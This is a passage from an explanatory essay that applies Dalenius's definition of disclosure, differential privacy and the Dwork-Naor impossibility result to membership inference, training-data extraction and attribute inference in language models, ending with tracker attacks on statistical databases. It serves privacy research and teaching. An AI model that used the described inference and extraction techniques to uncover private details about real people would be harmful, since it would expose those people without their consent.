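# Dalenius's desideratum and statistical disclosure control applied to membership inference and training-data extraction in large language models

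## What Dalenius meant by disclosure, and how it applies to a language model

Statistical disclosure control is a set of methods for publishing statistics from confidential data while limiting what they reveal about the people or firms in the data. National statistical offices developed it for censuses and surveys, partly in response to public unease. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, dates that unease to the 1960s and notes that the Netherlands held its last traditional census in 1971, after many objections. The field's European manual, the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), is now in its second edition.

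A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Its developer fits these numbers to an enormous collection of text, which includes emails, forum posts, court filings and other writing by and about real people. Researchers have found ways to test whether a given text was in the collection (membership inference) and ways to make a model reproduce parts of it (extraction). Statisticians had already studied similar problems in published tables, and the definition of disclosure that the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 is broad enough to cover both the old cases and the new ones. The older results were not about language models, so applying them to a model is an inference, and only experiments on models can settle whether it holds.

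### What agencies publish, and why removing names is not enough

Agencies release data in two main forms, tabulations and microdata. Tabulations give counts, such as the number of pensioners in each county by age, or magnitudes, such as the total sales of an industry. Microdata files have one line per person, household or firm, and researchers like them because they can tabulate them however they want. The US Census Bureau released its first public microdata sample in 1963, covering 0.1 percent of American households in the 1960 census. The samples from the 1970 census each covered one percent and identified areas with as few as 250,000 inhabitants, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978).

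Agencies remove names, addresses and social security numbers before they release microdata. The subcommittee explained that a risk remains because location, age, race and occupation, if detailed enough, can match only one person. Anyone who already knows those facts about that person can find the record and learn the rest of what it contains, such as income or marital history. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, report that 57 percent of the 308.7 million records in the confidential 2010 census file were unique on the combination of block, sex, age in years, race and Hispanic origin. Neighbours and landlords know most of these facts about the people around them.

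Sampling partly protects people from being identified. In a one-percent sample, any particular person has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the file, so a record that matches them may well belong to someone else. That protection disappears once the searcher knows that the person took part. The *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) calls this disclosure by response knowledge.

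Statisticians distinguish identity disclosure from attribute disclosure. Identity disclosure occurs when an intruder links a known individual to an element of the output. Attribute disclosure occurs when the intruder can determine the value of some variable for an individual. These definitions are close to Skinner's wording in *Statistical Disclosure Control For Survey Data*. Finding a neighbour's line in a microdata file is identity disclosure, and it normally brings attribute disclosure with it because the intruder can then read the rest of the line. But attribute disclosure can also occur when there are no individual lines to find. If a table shows that nobody in a village earns above a certain sum, anyone who knows a villager learns something about that villager's income.

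### The 1977 definition

Dalenius, known for his work on sample surveys and official statistics, turned to confidentiality in the 1970s, as *Data Swapping Variations on a Theme by Dalenius and Reiss* recounts. He developed his definition of disclosure alongside the American subcommittee, as a consultant to the Statistical Policy Division of the US Office of Management and Budget. The subcommittee had found no accepted definition. The statutes didn't help, because they banned identifiable publication so absolutely that following them literally would have stopped most federal statistics. Under an earlier proposal by the statistician Ivan Fellegi, disclosure occurred only if a user recognised someone in the data and then learned something new. The subcommittee judged this and other proposals too narrow, and reprinted Dalenius's text almost verbatim.

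Dalenius's framework starts from a total population T, for example all Swedish citizens. The survey reaches part of it, F, through a frame, which is a list or other means of access. Each member of F has an identifier I (a name or number), classifiers C (say, sex and age group) and survey characteristics X, Y, …, Z, which the survey set out to measure. The agency releases statistics S. Dalenius uses "extra-objective data", E, for any information relevant to these people that comes from outside the survey. Later writers call this auxiliary information.

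Now take any person K in T and any characteristic D, whose value for that person is D<sub>K</sub>. A disclosure has taken place, in Dalenius's definition, if the release of S lets someone determine D<sub>K</sub> "more accurately than is possible without access to S". Abowd and Hawes show how later authors put this into numbers, as a ratio of two probabilities:

P(D<sub>K</sub> = d | S, E) / P(D<sub>K</sub> = d | E)

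The denominator is the probability an outsider assigns to a value d from auxiliary information alone, and the numerator is the probability the same outsider assigns to d after seeing the release. If the ratio is 1 for every d, the release has not changed the outsider's beliefs about the value.

This definition is broad. The person need not be in F, so a survey can disclose something about someone who was never interviewed. D need not be something the survey measured. Disclosure requires only that D can be determined more accurately, not with certainty.

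One of the small tables in the 1978 report shows the definition at work. It counts the people who draw a benefit in each of two counties and splits them by race:

| Race | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| White | 15 | 0 |
| Black | 20 | 30 |
| Other | 5 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 30 |

Suppose an outsider's knowledge, E, is that a certain man in County B draws the benefit and that 50 of the 70 beneficiaries in the two counties together are black. Given E, the probability that the man is black is 50/70, or about 0.71. The table shows that all thirty beneficiaries in County B are black, which raises the probability to 1, a ratio of 1.4. The subcommittee called this exact disclosure. It happens even though the table has no names or small cells and the outsider has not found the man's record. If the table reported a diagnosis instead of race, it would be easy to see why an agency would care.

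In a second version of the table, County B has 28 black beneficiaries and two in the "other" group. The outsider can now rule out "white" and put the probability of "black" at 0.93. The subcommittee classed the first inference as approximate disclosure and the second as probability-based, and added that agencies may often see no need to prevent the second kind. Under Dalenius's wording, both are disclosures, and almost any count that carries information about a group discloses something about its members. For example, the County A figures would lead the same outsider to lower the estimate for "black" from 0.71 to 0.5 and raise the one for "white".

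Another of the subcommittee's examples shows how much can depend on E. A table gives the average monthly benefit for 36 recipients in one state as $190. The average alone doesn't reveal any individual's benefit, but if the law caps the payment at $190, all 36 must receive exactly that, since a single smaller payment would have lowered the average. The auxiliary information here is the legal cap, which is public and doesn't mention any of the recipients.

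### A definition that later readers took for a demand

Many accounts credit Dalenius with a much stronger position, that a release should never disclose anything. That wording comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. In the abstract of *Differential Privacy* (2006), the paper that introduced the concept, she credited Dalenius with the desideratum that users must learn nothing about a person from a database that they could not have learned some other way. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010), Dwork and Naor repeated it in slightly different words and proved that no useful release can satisfy it in general. Abowd and Hawes correctly call the 2010 sentence a paraphrase and print Dalenius's own words beside it. Shlomo less carefully puts an absolute sentence of this kind in quotation marks as Dalenius's, and *From Statistical Disclosure Control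 to Fair AI* (2026) does the same with Dwork and Naor's sentence.

Dalenius defined disclosure but did not ask agencies to eliminate it. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes section 18 of his 1977 paper, where he calls elimination "not operationally feasible" and says that it "would place unreasonable restrictions on the kind of statistics that can be released". The paraphrase is fair in one respect, because if any gain in accuracy is a disclosure, then a world without disclosures is the one Dwork described. That goal is still called "Dalenius's desideratum".

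The subcommittee took the same view in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology report. Its words are easy to confuse with Dalenius's because they appear directly above the text it reprinted. It called the concept of disclosure "a very broad one" and said a zero-risk rule would be undesirable because it would end a large proportion of the releases agencies were then making. It even held that a risk could be too low if keeping it down deprived the public of useful information. Agencies had to judge each release by the sensitivity of the data, the harm that disclosure might cause and the promises made to respondents.

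US federal statistics has worked from that position ever since. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), the federal system acknowledged in 1978 that any public release from confidential data carries some risk. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's later *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* describes the purpose of disclosure limitation as keeping that risk "very small". The correction also matters for language models, because Dalenius's definition can still be used to measure how much disclosure there is, even after a proof that some is unavoidable.

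Agencies also set aside one class of disclosures that the definition covers. Elliot and colleagues give the example of data in which income is correlated with the purchase price of homes. House prices are often public, so a stranger can use the published correlation to guess a homeowner's income. They call this inferential disclosure and say statistical offices generally do not worry about it, because statistics are meant to enable such inferences and because an aggregate pattern is often a poor guide to any one person. For this report, a more useful test is whether the guess depends on the homeowner's own record. If the release would support the same conclusion without that record, the conclusion is a population inference. By this test, what County B's table discloses is not entirely a population inference. Without one man's record, the table would show 29 black beneficiaries out of 29,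 which supports a very strong guess that the thirtieth is black but does not make it certain.

### A language model as a set of released statistics

To train a model, a developer first cuts the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, each often a word or a piece of one. The model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside that function, billions of them in a large model. For a text of n tokens x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>, the loss is the average surprise of the model at each token, given the ones before it:

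L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

A loss of zero would mean the model gave every actual token a probability of 1. Training starts from random weights, and each step computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts all the weights slightly to lower it. Later stages adjust the weights further, often using conversations and human or automated ratings.

The weights are thus calculated from the training records, as a census table is, and correspond to S in Dalenius's notation. The training collection supplies the data on F, and E is anything else an attacker can obtain, which for most attackers includes the public web. Dalenius divided S into macrostatistics, which describe sets of objects, and microstatistics, which give the values of individual objects. A model has the form of a macrostatistic, because all the training documents have adjusted the same weights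 and no part of the file is reserved for any one document. Experiments must determine whether it also behaves like one, since a model that outputs a stranger's email has released a microstatistic despite its form.

An attacker's access depends on how the developer releases the model. Someone who downloads the weights can compute the probability of any token in any context, and so the loss on any text, as often as their hardware allows. They can also inspect the model's internal calculations and train it further. The developer cannot monitor any of this or take back the downloaded weights.

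A user of a query interface sends a prompt and receives text. Some providers also return probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens. Others return none, so the user can only estimate them by repeating the prompt many times. The provider can log queries, limit their number, block outputs that match known text, or change the model at any time. This arrangement is close to what Elliot and colleagues call an analysis server, where users see the results of an analysis but never the data. Unlike downloaded weights, an interface may also include a search engine, so a passage in the answer may come from a page the system has just fetched. Such a passage is not evidence about the training data.

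### Memorisation, membership inference and extraction

A model has memorised a training text if it gives the text a higher probability than it would have if the text had been left out of training. A low loss alone does not establish this, because a model will have a low loss on a page listing the numbers from one to a hundred whether or not it trained on that page.

A table cell with only one contributor is the closest equivalent to memorisation in a language model. In another of the subcommittee's examples, an industry has a single establishment and a published sales total of $125 million, so the total is actually one firm's record. Memorisation is in this sense a property of the release, and it becomes a disclosure when somebody uses it.

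Membership inference means deciding from a release whether a given record was in the data used to produce it. With a language model, the attacker already has a candidate text, computes or estimates how well the model predicts it, and classifies it as a member if the prediction is better than expected for a text the model was not trained on.

Membership inference can be classed as identity disclosure or attribute disclosure, depending on the definition. Abowd and Hawes write identity disclosure as a choice between two hypotheses, that a person's identifier and characteristics are in F or that they are not, and membership inference is a choice of this kind. It fits Skinner's description less well, because the attacker doesn't link anyone to an unknown record and learns only that a known record was used. Membership can still be an attribute worth protecting. Shlomo discusses registers of people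 with cancer or HIV, where being on the list is itself sensitive, and the same would be true of a model trained only on the notes of an HIV clinic. Membership of a page from a general web crawl usually reveals little about the person who wrote it, though it may matter a good deal to a copyright holder.

Extraction is getting a model to output memorised training text verbatim or nearly so. The attacker does not need to have the text beforehand. The probability that the model outputs a passage exactly can be calculated from the passage's loss. If a 50-token passage has an average loss of 0.1 per token after a certain prompt, a model sampling from its unaltered probabilities will produce it exactly with probability e<sup>−5</sup>, or about once in 150 attempts. At an average loss of 3, the probability is e<sup>−150</sup>, which is too low for this to happen in practice.

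Extraction most closely resembles the release of a microdata record, except that no agency has removed the names first. If an attacker prompts a model with a woman's name and gets back her correct telephone number, that is attribute disclosure. If an extracted medical story has enough detail to identify its subject, that is identity disclosure, which immediately leads to attribute disclosure. The 1978 subcommittee distinguished a search for a specific individual from a "fishing expedition", in which the intruder looks for any record that can be identified. Similarly, some attacks on models start from a person or a document, while others generate text in bulk and then check which parts are real.

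### Where text departs from a table

Dalenius could assign each column of data the function of identifying people, classifying them or giving other information about them. Running text has no columns, so a developer who wants to remove identifiers must first find them. A name may appear in a signature, a file path or a joke, and a phrase with no name in it, such as "the only midwife on the island", may still identify someone. Software that looks for names and numbers will miss such phrases.

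It is also unclear where one record ends in a language model's training data. A line in a microdata file stands for one person, household or firm, and the agency knows which. An email thread contains the words of everyone who replied, and a forum page may have two hundred authors. Information about one person may also be spread over thousands of documents, many written by other people. Anyone who promises to limit the influence of "one record" on a model must therefore define the unit of privacy, which might be a token sequence, a document or everything from one user. If a man's address appears in forty documents, a guarantee that covers each document separately may still allow someone to extract the address.

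Population inference is also more serious with text. A model that has learned how dialect words vary by region can use a few paragraphs of a stranger's writing to guess where they grew up. It can do this even if the stranger wrote none of its training data, so no method that limits the influence of single records will stop it. Under the 1977 definition, this inference is a disclosure. Statistical offices would allow it, but their second reason, that aggregate patterns predict individuals poorly, looks weaker when an attacker can give the model pages of the individual's own writing.

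Much of the training text is already public. Dalenius's definition accounts for this because it compares what an attacker can determine with S to what the same attacker can determine without it. If a simple search would find a paragraph, extracting it adds almost nothing to E and is hardly a disclosure, even if the copy is exact. The subcommittee made a similar allowance for facts "available in public records", and thought that many data grow less sensitive with age. But people delete posts, courts seal files, and a page that was technically public may have been so obscure that nobody who cared could have found it. In those cases E has shrunk, or was never as large as it looked, but the weights have not changed since training ended, so extracting the text can still be a disclosure.

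## Why no useful release can meet the desideratum in full

Dalenius thought it impractical to eliminate disclosure. Nearly thirty years later, Dwork published a proof, worked out with the cryptographer Moni Naor, that no useful release can eliminate it. The obstacle is auxiliary information, which is what readers already know. An agency cannot control this knowledge, and some of it is harmless until it is combined with a published number.

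Dwork illustrated this with a story about height. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that an agency publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. A reader has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but he can work out her height only with the table. By the 1977 definition the table has disclosed her height, even though it doesn't mention her and the survey may not have included her. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork retold the story with Turing in place of Gross and added the condition that nobody could feasibly learn the averages any other way. The $190 benefit cap in the 1978 report had the same role as the remark about Gross's height.

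### From one story to every useful release

An agency cannot generally rule out such accidents by choosing other statistics or adding some random error. Dwork and Naor showed how to construct a damaging piece of auxiliary information for any release from which readers learn something, subject to a few technical conditions.

Their proof starts from a list of yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether average income rose in each county. The answers, written as a string of bits, form the utility vector w. A useful release lets readers work out most of w, which they could not have predicted beforehand. The proof also uses a secret y, a string of ℓ bits that would breach someone's privacy if revealed.

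The proof then uses three parties. A generator sees the whole confidential file and writes a hint, z. An adversary receives the hint and the release, while a simulator receives only the hint. If the adversary can nearly always find y and the simulator hardly ever can, the release is what enables the adversary to find it. To write such a hint, the generator uses the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random string of the same length (the pad) using XOR (⊕). XOR gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ, so applying the same pad twice restores the message.

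1. The generator finds a secret y in the file and computes w.
2. The generator picks a random seed s and feeds w and s into a randomness extractor, a function that turns a long and partly predictable string into a short one that is almost perfectly random. The result is the pad, r = Ext(w, s).
3. The hint is z = (s, y ⊕ r).
4. The adversary reads w off the release, recomputes r from w and s, and recovers the secret, because (y ⊕ r) ⊕ r = y.

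For example, the secret might be a patient's four-bit diagnosis code, 1011. A simple extractor computes each bit of the pad from a randomly chosen group of answers, setting the bit to 0 if the number of yeses in the group is even and 1 if it is odd. If the seed assigns answers 2, 5 and 9 to the first bit, and two of them are yes, that bit is 0. If three more groups give 1, 1 and 0, the pad is 0110. The hint then consists of the list of groups and the string 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

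The adversary looks up the same answers in the release, gets 0110, and computes 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011. The simulator has the list of groups but not the answers. A pad of 0000 would make the secret 1101, a pad of 0001 would make it 1100, and so on through sixteen equally likely pads, so the hint rules out no diagnosis. If all sixteen codes were equally likely beforehand, the simulator guesses correctly one time in sixteen, while the adversary is correct every time.

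Real answers are never perfectly random, which is where the conditions come in. Dwork and Naor measured unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability of the likeliest value. A list whose likeliest version has probability 1/1024, for example, has 10 bits. When the adversary learns all of w, the proof needs at least 3ℓ + Υ bits, where Υ is a margin for the extractor's imperfections. It also needs a secret of length ℓ to exist in all but a fraction γ of possible databases. Finally, someone who has the release but no hint must have only a small chance, at most μ, of finding a secret, since otherwise the agency has simply published it. Under these conditions, the adversary's probability of success exceeds the simulator's by at least

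1 − (γ + μ + η + 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>)

where η is the extractor's error. For the diagnosis code, with γ = 0, μ = 1/16 and η = 1/32, the guaranteed gap is 27/32, or about 0.84, and the list of answers needs 22 bits of min-entropy. That is a modest amount for a statistical table. Longer secrets and better extractors bring the gap close to 1.

Random error in the release can change the pad, because a single wrong answer can flip one of its bits. Dwork and Naor handled this with a fuzzy extractor, which supplies an extra public string built with an error-correcting code. Anyone with this string and a nearly correct list of answers can recover exactly the same pad. Because the string might itself leak something about the data, the generator first runs the agency's own release procedure in private and derives the string from the noisy result, which the agency by assumption considers safe to publish.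 Noise light enough to leave most answers usable therefore does not prevent recovery of the pad. The attack also takes little computing power if the generator can find a secret efficiently, so an agency cannot rely on computational difficulty for protection.

Only a release that conveys no information, such as an empty file or a page of random digits, is exempt from the theorem. Dwork contrasted this with encryption, which can achieve a similar guarantee. An encrypted message can be useful to its recipient and useless to an eavesdropper because only the recipient has the key. The intended reader of a statistical table may also be the attacker, so no key can give information to one and withhold it from the other.

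Dwork and Naor called their adversary "arguably contrived" and warned readers not to give up on disclosure control because of it. The generator must know the diagnosis to hide it, and anyone who knows a diagnosis could simply tell people. So the theorem doesn't show how often releases harm anyone. It rules out the desideratum because the desideratum promises protection whatever readers already know. The height story and the benefit cap also suggest that people can come across hints like the generator's without anyone having planted them.

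### Harm to people who are not in the data

Dwork thought it remarkable that the result applies to people outside the database. The keynote slides *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis* give a less artificial example of this than the one about Terry Gross. An insurance company knows that Alice smokes, and it raises her rates after a medical study finds that smoking and lung cancer are correlated. It would have done the same if she had refused to take part, because one record among thousands barely affects the correlation. If the company put her risk of the disease at 1 percent before the study and 5 percent after it, the ratio from the 1977 definition is 5, which is a large disclosure about someone who may not have taken part in the study.

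Many researchers tried to save the desideratum by relaxing it, so that a reader's beliefs about a person could change only a little. Dwork responded with the example of a reader who wrongly believes that everyone has two left feet. When the data correct this belief, the reader's view of every person changes drastically, yet nobody has lost any privacy. Limiting how much beliefs about individuals can change also limits learning general facts, since general facts apply to individuals. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises the same objection to comparing beliefs before and after a release, which would count even the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a violation.

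### Comparing a release with and without one record

Differential privacy, which Dwork developed with Frank McSherry and others, replaces the before-and-after comparison with a different one. It compares the release with what the same procedure would have produced if one record had been missing. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all data sets D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> that differ by the presence of one record, and for every set O of possible outputs,

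Pr[M(D<sub>1</sub>) ∈ O] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D<sub>2</sub>) ∈ O]

Either data set can be the larger one, so the limit applies whether a record is added or removed. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make an output at most about 11 percent more likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0, no record can change the probability of any output, so the output cannot depend on the data.

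Suppose an agency publishes a count of the smokers in a town, which one resident can change by at most 1. The agency adds random noise whose probability falls by a factor of e<sup>ε</sup> with each unit of distance from zero, so the probability of any published figure differs by at most that factor between true counts of 4,000 and 3,999. With ε = 1, the average error is one person, which hardly matters in a count of that size. Dwork proved that the method works for any numerical statistic if the noise is proportional to the largest change that one record can cause.

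Many practical systems use a looser version with a second parameter, δ, added to the right-hand side of the inequality. In the strict version, an output that is impossible without a record must also be impossible with it. As Dwork pointed out, this rules out publishing a random sample of the records, because Alice's record cannot appear in the sample if she isn't in the file. With δ = 0.01, a one-percent microdata sample would satisfy the looser version, although it completely exposes one person in a hundred. Practitioners therefore want δ to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

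Bayes' rule turns the definition into a statement about what an observer can come to believe. Suppose the observer is wondering whether Alice's record is in the data. The odds after seeing the release are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the output's probability with her record to its probability without it. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e<sup>ε</sup>, so a prior probability p can rise to at most

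e<sup>ε</sup>p / (1 + (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)p)

| Prior | Highest posterior, ε = 0.1 | Highest posterior, ε = 1 | Highest posterior, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |

With ε = 1, Alice's record can raise a suspicion of 1 percent to at most about 2.7 percent, and a typical output will change it much less. The limit is higher if the observer already knows that Alice is in the data and wants to know what her record contains. Exchanging a smoker's record for a non-smoker's takes one removal and one addition, so the factor is e<sup>2ε</sup> and the 1 percent could become 6.9 percent. Some versions of the definition count an exchange as a single step, which makes the factor e<sup>ε</sup> again.

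The study may still raise the insurer's estimate for Alice from 1 to 5 percent because of what everyone else's records reveal. Differential privacy limits only the further change that her own record could cause. In correspondence printed in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, the Census Bureau's disclosure avoidance team called this a posterior-to-posterior comparison and preferred it because a cap on the change from prior to posterior would stop people learning anything new from the data. ε is still hard to choose because few people have an intuition for it. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) translates it into limits on an adversary's beliefs, and *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) works from the posterior-to-posterior comparison.

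### When other people's records reveal the same fact

The calculation above assumes that Alice's presence reveals nothing about the other records, but it often reveals something about them. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala based an objection on this dependence in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). They proved that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without some assumption about how the data were generated, and they argued that this limit applies to differential privacy too.

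In one of their examples, Bob lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. Suppose an agency publishes the number of cases at Bob's address with noise added at ε = 1. The noise hides the difference between ten cases and nine, as the definition requires. But an observer only needs to tell ten from zero, and if they guess "infected" whenever the published figure is above five, they will be wrong about 0.3 percent of the time.

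The agency has kept its promise here. Dwork stated in 2006 that the cap for a group of c people is e<sup>cε</sup> instead of e<sup>ε</sup>. For Bob's household that is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, enough to turn a suspicion of 1 percent into near certainty. A defender of the definition can reply that this is a population inference, since the records of Bob's nine relatives would have revealed his infection even if his own had been left out. That reply is consistent, though few people would call nine relatives in one house a population. The agency could make the household the unit of privacy and add ten times as much noise, but it would first have to know which records are correlated, which is the kind of assumption Kifer and Machanavajjhala had in mind.

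Differential privacy does not count learning about one record from the others as a violation. Han and Wang argue more generally, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, that such inferences can still disclose private information if they are accurate.

### Whether an accurate guess can be a breach

The same disagreement came up over the 2020 US census. In 2021, political scientists and statisticians tested the Census Bureau's new, differentially private tables by using them to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Their method combined how common a name is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the voter's neighbourhood. The predictions were about as accurate as those made with the older tables, and the researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

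Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, called this a serious mistake. Someone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes and concludes that he has a raised risk of cancer is applying a finding that may have been made before he was born. To treat this as a violation is, in their words, "to define science to be a privacy attack". The race predictions rely on a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, so a voter who moves across the country may get a different prediction.

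In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022), Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues replied on behalf of the original group. They agreed that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy, but denied that differential privacy is the only definition of privacy that courts or the public might care about. They then measured how much the census data improved the predictions.

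| Names used | Error rate without census data | Error rate with the new census data |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 40.9% | 15.5% |
| First and last | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| First, middle and last | 19.0% | 10.2% |

With all three names, the release changed the estimated probability of a voter's true race by an average factor of 1.96 for white voters and 14.0 for Asian voters. For one individual, the factor was over a thousand. Kenny and colleagues also quoted a report that the Bureau had commissioned from JASON, an advisory group of scientists. Everyone is supposed to be in a census, so learning that a particular person is in it does no harm, and JASON thought the Bureau should worry about inferences instead.

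These figures compare predictions before and after the release, so they measure disclosure in Dalenius's sense, and by that standard it was large. They don't show how much of the improvement depended on each voter's own census form. It would be very little in a block with hundreds of residents, but could be nearly all of it in a block with one family, much as with the beneficiaries in County B. Bun and colleagues are right about the principle, but the Bureau's formal guarantee is too weak to establish that the predictions were purely population inferences. Its ε was 19.61, which Kenny and colleagues calculated allows a factor of more than 328 million.

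In a similar, earlier case from medicine, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's genes and background (*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*). They found that an attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. Whether this exposes the people in the training data depends on whether the attack works better on them than on patients whose data was not used.

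JASON's argument works against any test that looks only at membership, but the with-and-without comparison is broader because it limits everything a record contributes, including any information about race. People who worry about inference are right that an accurate guess can hurt someone whatever its source. Alice pays the higher premium either way, but the remedies differ. If the harm came from her record, the researchers could have prevented it by leaving her out or adding noise. If it came from the link between smoking and cancer, they could have prevented it only by suppressing the finding, and once the finding is published, prevention requires a rule about how insurers may use it. This is a practical reason to measure the two sources of harm separately, whichever of them one calls a privacy problem.

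### What a language model can infer from a stranger's writing

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* that a language model can infer a stranger's location, income and education from that person's ordinary posts, which serve as the auxiliary information.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of inferring personal details from a single paragraph. The paragraph's writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), mentions paying 28 for snacks and karak (a spiced tea), and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. From these clues an attacker can place the writer in Doha, although the paragraph names neither the city nor the country, and estimate an age of 28 to 33. The city is a strong guess, but the age range looks too narrow, since a pupil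 who was seven in 2010 would now be about 23.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). One test used SynthPAI, a collection of posts by invented people, with 700 labels for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. Staab and colleagues' method did best, with 88.7 percent of its answers correct. The scoring was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and a larger region could count for a place. Because the people are invented, the model could not have memorised real records about them.

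Khan and colleagues tested only age and sex on real Reddit comments, after removing comments in which users stated either directly. Staab and colleagues' method got 94.8 percent right on the 143 users that all three methods could process. Khan and colleagues' method, which traces each guess to specific posts, typically cited about 3 percent of a user's history. Given only the cited posts, the model still inferred the attribute in 51.9 percent of cases, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random posts. This indicates that much of the information came from the posts in the prompt. However, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on some of the same comments, so the Reddit result is weaker evidence than the SynthPAI result that memorisation played no part.

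Models can also infer personal information from material the person didn't write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini estimated people's characteristics from the advertisements they had seen online. It chose the right age bracket 41 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for always guessing the most common bracket, and its wrong guesses were usually close. Income was hard for both the model and human judges to infer from a short browsing session. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes an April 2025 trend of uploading photographs of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the place correctly.

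*Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools that mask names do little to prevent such inferences, because a distinctive landmark can still reveal a city.

Each of these inferences breaches the desideratum as worded, and none requires a memorised record. A model fails if it can connect karak with the Gulf. To pass, it would have to lack the general knowledge that people want from it. This is a practical form of Dwork and Naor's theorem. The literal desideratum therefore cannot be the standard that language models must meet, because a model that has memorised nothing would fail it along with one that has memorised someone's medical file.

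Comparing models trained with and without a person's data can distinguish population inferences from disclosures that depend on that data. For example, two models might have the same training data except that only one was trained on a particular man's emails. If both models place him in Doha when given a paragraph of his writing, his emails did not cause the guess, so it is a population inference. If only the model trained on his emails produces his telephone number, including them made the difference. Training with differential privacy would limit that difference in advance, and experiments can estimate it afterwards.

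The result still depends on the unit of privacy. Suppose nine people quote a woman's forum post about her illness, and the developer removes only the original. The models trained with and without the original may well both repeat the story. That will look like a population inference, but the story comes from the copies of her post, as in the case of Bob's household.

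## Subtracting one release from another

Differential privacy compares a release with the one that would have appeared without a given record. If both releases are available, an outsider can make the same comparison, possibly just by subtracting one from the other. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) gives the example of an electrical engineering department with one female professor. The department publishes the total salary of its professors and the total for the men. Each figure covers a group, but the difference between them is her salary. This method of isolating a record is called differencing.

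### A minimum size for every answer

In the 1970s, computer scientists began to study databases that answered statistical questions on demand. A user described a group, such as women over 60 with diabetes, and the database returned a count or a total for the matching records, which are called the query set. An obvious safeguard is to refuse any query whose query set has fewer than k records. The database must also refuse query sets of more than n − k records, where n is the number of records it holds. Otherwise a user could ask for the total for everyone and the total for everyone but one person, then subtract to find that person's value.

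Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that users can almost always get around this rule. They used an invented college with twelve employees:

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20,000 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15,000 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
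| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18,000 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10,000 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18,000 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20,000 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |

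Suppose k is 2, so the database answers only queries about groups of 2 to 10 people. A user knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science and wants to know her salary. The database refuses a query about female computer science professors because only one person matches. But it will report that the five women earn $90,000 in total, and that the four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The group of four women is called an individual tracker, and the user needs a new tracker for each target. Schlörer had earlier described a version of this attack that needed only counts.

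A general tracker is a single group T that works for every target. If q(C) is the total for a group C that the database refuses to report, then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

Every record is either in T or outside it. The two groups on the left of the minus signs therefore include everybody once and the members of C twice. Subtracting T and not-T removes everybody once, which leaves C. With the men as T, Dodd's salary comes from these four answers:

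| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Female computer science professors, or men | 8 | $119,000 |
| Female computer science professors, or women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

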